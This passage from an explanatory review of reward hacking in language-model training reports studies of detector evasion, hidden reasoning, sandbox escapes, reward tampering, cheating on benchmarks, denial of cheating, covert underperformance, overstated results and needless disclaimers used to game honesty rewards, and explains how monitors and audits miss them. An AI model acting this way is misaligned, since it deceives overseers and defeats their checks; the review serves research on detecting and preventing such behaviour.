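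Deng and colleagues use a detector to choose how to train, not to change the reward, so the policy has no direct incentive to evade the detector. They fit a simulator to a few small training runs, then use it to predict the step at which at least half of a larger model's attempts will be hacks. Across eight training set-ups, the simulator's error in predicting the median step was 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs of the same set-up had an error of 23.5%, which shows how much repeated runs vary. Problem orders chosen with the simulator let training continue 96.6% longer before half of the attempts were hacks.

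### Better designs on the other two tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned from coding to the medical and biography tasks. They replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones and lowered the thresholds so that the auditors caught more hacks. They also used a more capable judge and dropped the attempts the probe flagged rather than penalising them. The table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with training without an auditor.

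| Task | Auditor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

On the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not measurably lower it. The judge's result is close to an exception to the paper's conclusion that every effective method lowers performance somewhat. However, the probe was imprecise, flagging 75% of hacks and 48% of honest answers in a test set at its chosen threshold. The researchers also chose that threshold using labelled outputs from the same environment, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have.

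The biography probe failed mainly because training produced hacks it had not learned to recognise. It caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking spread. Using easier prompts and dropping flagged attempts made the result slightly worse here, so not all the lessons from coding applied.

The improved judge removed almost all hacking from the biographies but recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Before training, 23% of the policy's claims were true. That share rose to 49% after training without the loophole and fell to 11% after training with the loophole and no auditor. With the improved judge, the share was 32%.

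The biographies also show that a developer who chooses a policy by its performance score alone can end up with one that invents facts. The study's overall score adds the number of claims, their accuracy and the writing quality, with equal weight. The policy that invented facts scored 1.46, and the one trained with the improved judge scored 1.25.

### Reading a frozen model instead

Representation evasion is impossible if the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, because training can't change that copy. Semantic evasion is still possible. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. The policy answered questions about facts given in its prompt, and an answer counted as a lie if it contradicted those facts.

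A lie detector influenced the labels for a reward model, which then trained the policy. The labels valued a lie that the detector missed at 2, the truth at 1, and a lie that it caught at −1. If the detector caught a random share *t* of lies, then

average value of a lie = 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth would earn more reward than lying whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies. But policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They had learned which lies the detector missed, and nearly all of their lies got past it. When the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, training produced mostly honest policies. GPT-4o, which did not influence training, identified the lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

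With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a stronger KL penalty also reduced lying towards zero. When the penalty's weight was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Wong and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which may partly explain why they saw so much evasion, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

The other choice was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of the policy's own attempts. It held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the policy had less opportunity to discover what gets past the detector, but DPO usually produces weaker models than GRPO.

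Cundy and Gleave also found traces of evasion in the detector's raw scores. One policy lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all its answers scored below the threshold for a flag. Many still scored much higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms. An auditor who tracks the whole distribution of scores can notice such a shift even when the number of flags is falling.

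*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) got a more encouraging result by training Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims, with rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the model. After 360 steps, the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from finding and correcting claims as the model wrote, and only 10 points came from the policy itself making fewer errors.

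Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the policy had learned to fool the probes. The policy made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it was not avoiding errors by saying less. However, the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the probes' training data and counted the false claims. If the policy had learned to exploit an error that Gemini and the probes share, this evaluation could have missed it. The researchers checked some labels by hand, which reduces but does not remove that risk.

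### Effects on visible reasoning

Wong and colleagues switched off the policy's written reasoning, so their experiments can't show whether an audit makes it less informative. Developers often use written reasoning as a further check, because a policy may write down a plan to hack before carrying it out. OpenAI found that penalising such plans can teach a policy to hide them.

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that training against an auditor that sees only the final output can still make the model's reasoning less revealing. This may happen because the reasoning shapes the output that follows it. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to outputs that pass the audit, training reinforces that reasoning along with the output, even though the auditor never reads it. Hiding the reasoning from the auditor is therefore not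 enough to make the reasoning a reliable held-out check.

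## What developers report from large training runs

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on one of the company's reasoning models. A second language model read the first model's reasoning during training on programming tasks and flagged plans to cheat the tests. When the researchers reduced the model's reward for flagged plans, it mostly stopped writing them down but kept cheating. They advised developers not to train directly against written reasoning, even if some cheating remains, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

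Developers can break this advice by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's runs had unintentionally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic traced this to several misconfigurations in its training software and has since added technical safeguards against it.

### Anthropic's checks on its environments

An environment consists of a task, the software the policy works in, and the verifier that scores the policy's work. Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in training, and has since built tools to monitor what its models learn from their environments. The tools began as a few classifiers and grew into an automated review of every environment before and during a run.

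In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before this behaviour, changed the environments and resumed training. A rollback removes what the policy has already learned from a hack, which withholding later rewards does not do directly, but it is practical only if someone notices the hack within days.

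By that spring Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. That figure also includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so it isn't a hacking rate. The flagged environments were in use even though Anthropic had been looking for such faults for more than a year.

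Anthropic found that some flawed environments stayed in training longer because human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives. The mistake is understandable when most flags are false alarms. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic also built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. Anthropic modified the version used in training so that the policy would have no incentive to evade the classifier, but does not explain how.

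### Training only on faulty environments

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), among others, as evidence that models trained to hack rewards also misbehave on unrelated prompts. It adds that inoculation prompting only partly limits this effect.

Anthropic has since tested this on a larger scale. It deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments that its monitoring or quality reviews had found to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its task. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and evade safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

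The comparison with the starting model is good evidence that hacking in training caused the change. It is much weaker evidence of how much Anthropic's audits achieve, because this run contained only faulty environments, whereas an unaudited production run would contain a mixture of sound and faulty ones. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but it has not published a run with the ordinary mixture and no audits, which would test this.

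### The MiMo-V2.6 pipeline

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of audits in a large run. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro, a model with about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for Flash, which has 310 billion. Most of the tasks involved programming, and a common hack was to find the published fix for a bug and copy it. For example, a policy that had to repair the testing tool pytest tried to install a newer version and read the fix from its source code.

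Xiaomi's defences come in six stages:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on corrected examples of its own earlier hacks. In each example it recognises the faulty reasoning and continues from the task description.
2. Developers clean the environments. They remove build logs, leftover patches and later versions of the project, and cut off access to the network.
3. A coding agent attempts each programming task four times. An auditing agent then works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. Disagreements point to tests that are too lax or too strict.
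4. A "hack agent" searches the prepared environments for exploits. Developers repair what it finds and run it again, until it can find no successful exploit in any environment.
5. During training, regular offline audits of recorded episodes look for new shortcuts, which lead to further repairs.
6. For many of the programming tasks, a language-model grader examines all the attempts in a group together, and can run its own tests. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before the algorithm computes the advantages.

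The hack agent found many exploits that the cleaning had missed and that had never appeared in training. Repairs took several rounds because each new search exposed more weaknesses. This is consistent with the new exploits found in SWE-bench Pro after its repair.

Suppose four of 16 attempts pass the tests, and one of the four copied a published fix. Once the grader sets that attempt's reward to zero, the other three each have an advantage of +0.81.

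The grader then ranks the remaining solutions by quality and moves advantage from worse ones to better ones. If it gives the three solutions quality factors of 1, 1 and 0.5, the formula multiplies each advantage by its factor and then by 1.2, which keeps their total the same. The results are +0.98, +0.98 and +0.49. A solution that looks like a workaround therefore gets a smaller advantage even if the grader can't prove it is a hack. But this makes the grader's quality judgments part of the reward, so the policy could learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly.

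### What the 2% figure counts

Xiaomi reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the share refers to all of them, a single step could have included up to about 500 confirmed hacks.

The true share of hacks could be higher, because the log contains only those that the audit caught. If the logged share were 2%, the true share would be 4% if the audit caught half of the hacks and 10% if it caught a fifth. The definition of a hack is also narrow, because the grader removes a reward only when an attempt depended on an external or leaked answer. A program that exploits a gap in the tests can keep its reward. The grader also examines only groups with both accepted and rejected attempts. If all 16 attempts in a group used the same leak, the grader would not check them, but they would not change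 the policy either, because Xiaomi filters out groups with uniform results.

A low count of flags can also mean that hacking has moved elsewhere or escaped notice, so scores on separate benchmarks are a useful check. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during training and Flash from 48.7% to 65.7%. In another experiment, scores rose from about 50% to 66% with three agent programs that Xiaomi had not used in training. Undetected hacks therefore can't have displaced real learning on a large scale, unless the benchmark has the same loopholes as the training tasks.

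Xiaomi also compared two smaller runs of Flash on programming tasks, one with the group grader and one without it. Without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer and gains in the pass rate became hard to sustain. Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation checks and changed settings just for the evaluation. Policies trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise patches. This is direct evidence that the grader improved behaviour, but the comparison tests the grader as a whole, and Xiaomi gives no hacking rates for the two runs. The benefit may come from the quality ranking rather than from the removal of confirmed hacks.

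### Rates in the system cards

Developers publish some measurements of reward hacking in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on tasks that have no honest solution. The table compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

| Impossible task | Instruction against hacking | Opus 4.6 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
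|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Programming | Yes | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 31.6 | 3.8 |

Mythos Preview, whose training Anthropic had partly rolled back, hacked less than the other model in all four conditions. Most of the improvement came when the prompt forbade hacking. Without that instruction, Mythos Preview still hacked more than a third of the impossible programming problems. These rates don't show how much of the improvement came from the rollback and how much from other differences between the two models.

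Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card for Claude Fable 5, reports results from monitoring during training in programming environments where the risk of hacking the grader was high. About 24% of training episodes there showed hidden awareness of being graded, and the blog describes 6% as actively exploitative. An auditor who reads only the written reasoning would miss this awareness.

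In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover more than reward hacking. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that the model is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect, so part of the drop in flags may reflect misbehaviour that went undetected.

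The size of the improvement is uncertain because some of the fall in flags may come from weaker detection. The news publication Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Outside tests of finished models

Independent testers have no access to the training runs, but they can apply the same test to models from different developers. In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. When METR asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them.

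The newest models do much better on at least one test. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

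OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

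Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, though the order of the top few models could be. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model could still recognise that a scenario looks like a test.

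Other tests from 2026 found much more cheating, especially in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when the testers asked.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited each of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 security challenges. Without special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The audits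 covered different models and used different denominators, but the gap suggests that a low rate is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the auditor looked.

Kouremetis also tested prompts that forbade cheating. The strictest one listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system, so an auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

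### Reward-seeking

A model that hacks less may now care more about the task, or it may be better at predicting what the grader checks. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour.

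The researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies take the same test, and the difference in their behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

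Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a run in OpenAI's o3 training that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest and can finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
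|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming evaluations, its tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and developers. Training that rewards hacking has a similar effect, and in the open model gpt-oss-120b it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

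If a graded audit convinced the late checkpoint that the grader rewards honesty, the developer would see broken promises in 9% of attempts, but could not tell from that rate how the model would act under a grader with other priorities. Reading the model's reasoning would help only partly. On tests aimed at this behaviour, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of attempts but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of attempts they acted to satisfy the grader without openly reasoning about it.

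The missing safety training limits what can be concluded from these results about released models. But OpenAI's post about the paper lists reports of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reasoning about graders, so the behavior is not confined to o3.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

The most direct test of whether falling rates reflect recognition used Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without one extra line in the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

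| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The results support both explanations. The newer model cheated 23 points less than the older one without the line, which looks like a real improvement, and 46 points less with it. A developer who used only tests that are easy to recognise would report twice the improvement. Even the 23-point difference may partly reflect recognition, because the model may suspect a test without being told.

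The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The extra line might also work as a reminder to behave well rather than as information about grading, but other observations in the post suggest recognition. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments built as traps, but it did exploit a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark. By peralice's estimate, it exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5. At first, peralice took an automated grader's flags on some of its solutions for false positives, because the model's description of its work gave different numbers from its code.

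Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. A monitor that read this reasoning accepted the claim and would have missed the incident. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

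In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The newer models may be more careful about real systems, or their stated beliefs may be a poor guide to what they would do.

Recognizing tests is unlikely to explain the whole fall in measured rates. If it did, strong models from every developer should do well on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its runs. Fable 5.2 also improved without the line about testing, and the tasks in OpenAI's simulation came from its own internal programming work, which should look less like a test than an invented scenario would. A model's hacking rate still depends heavily on the test used. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have identical figures on Gray Swan's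 benchmark, but on peralice's set of traps Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%.
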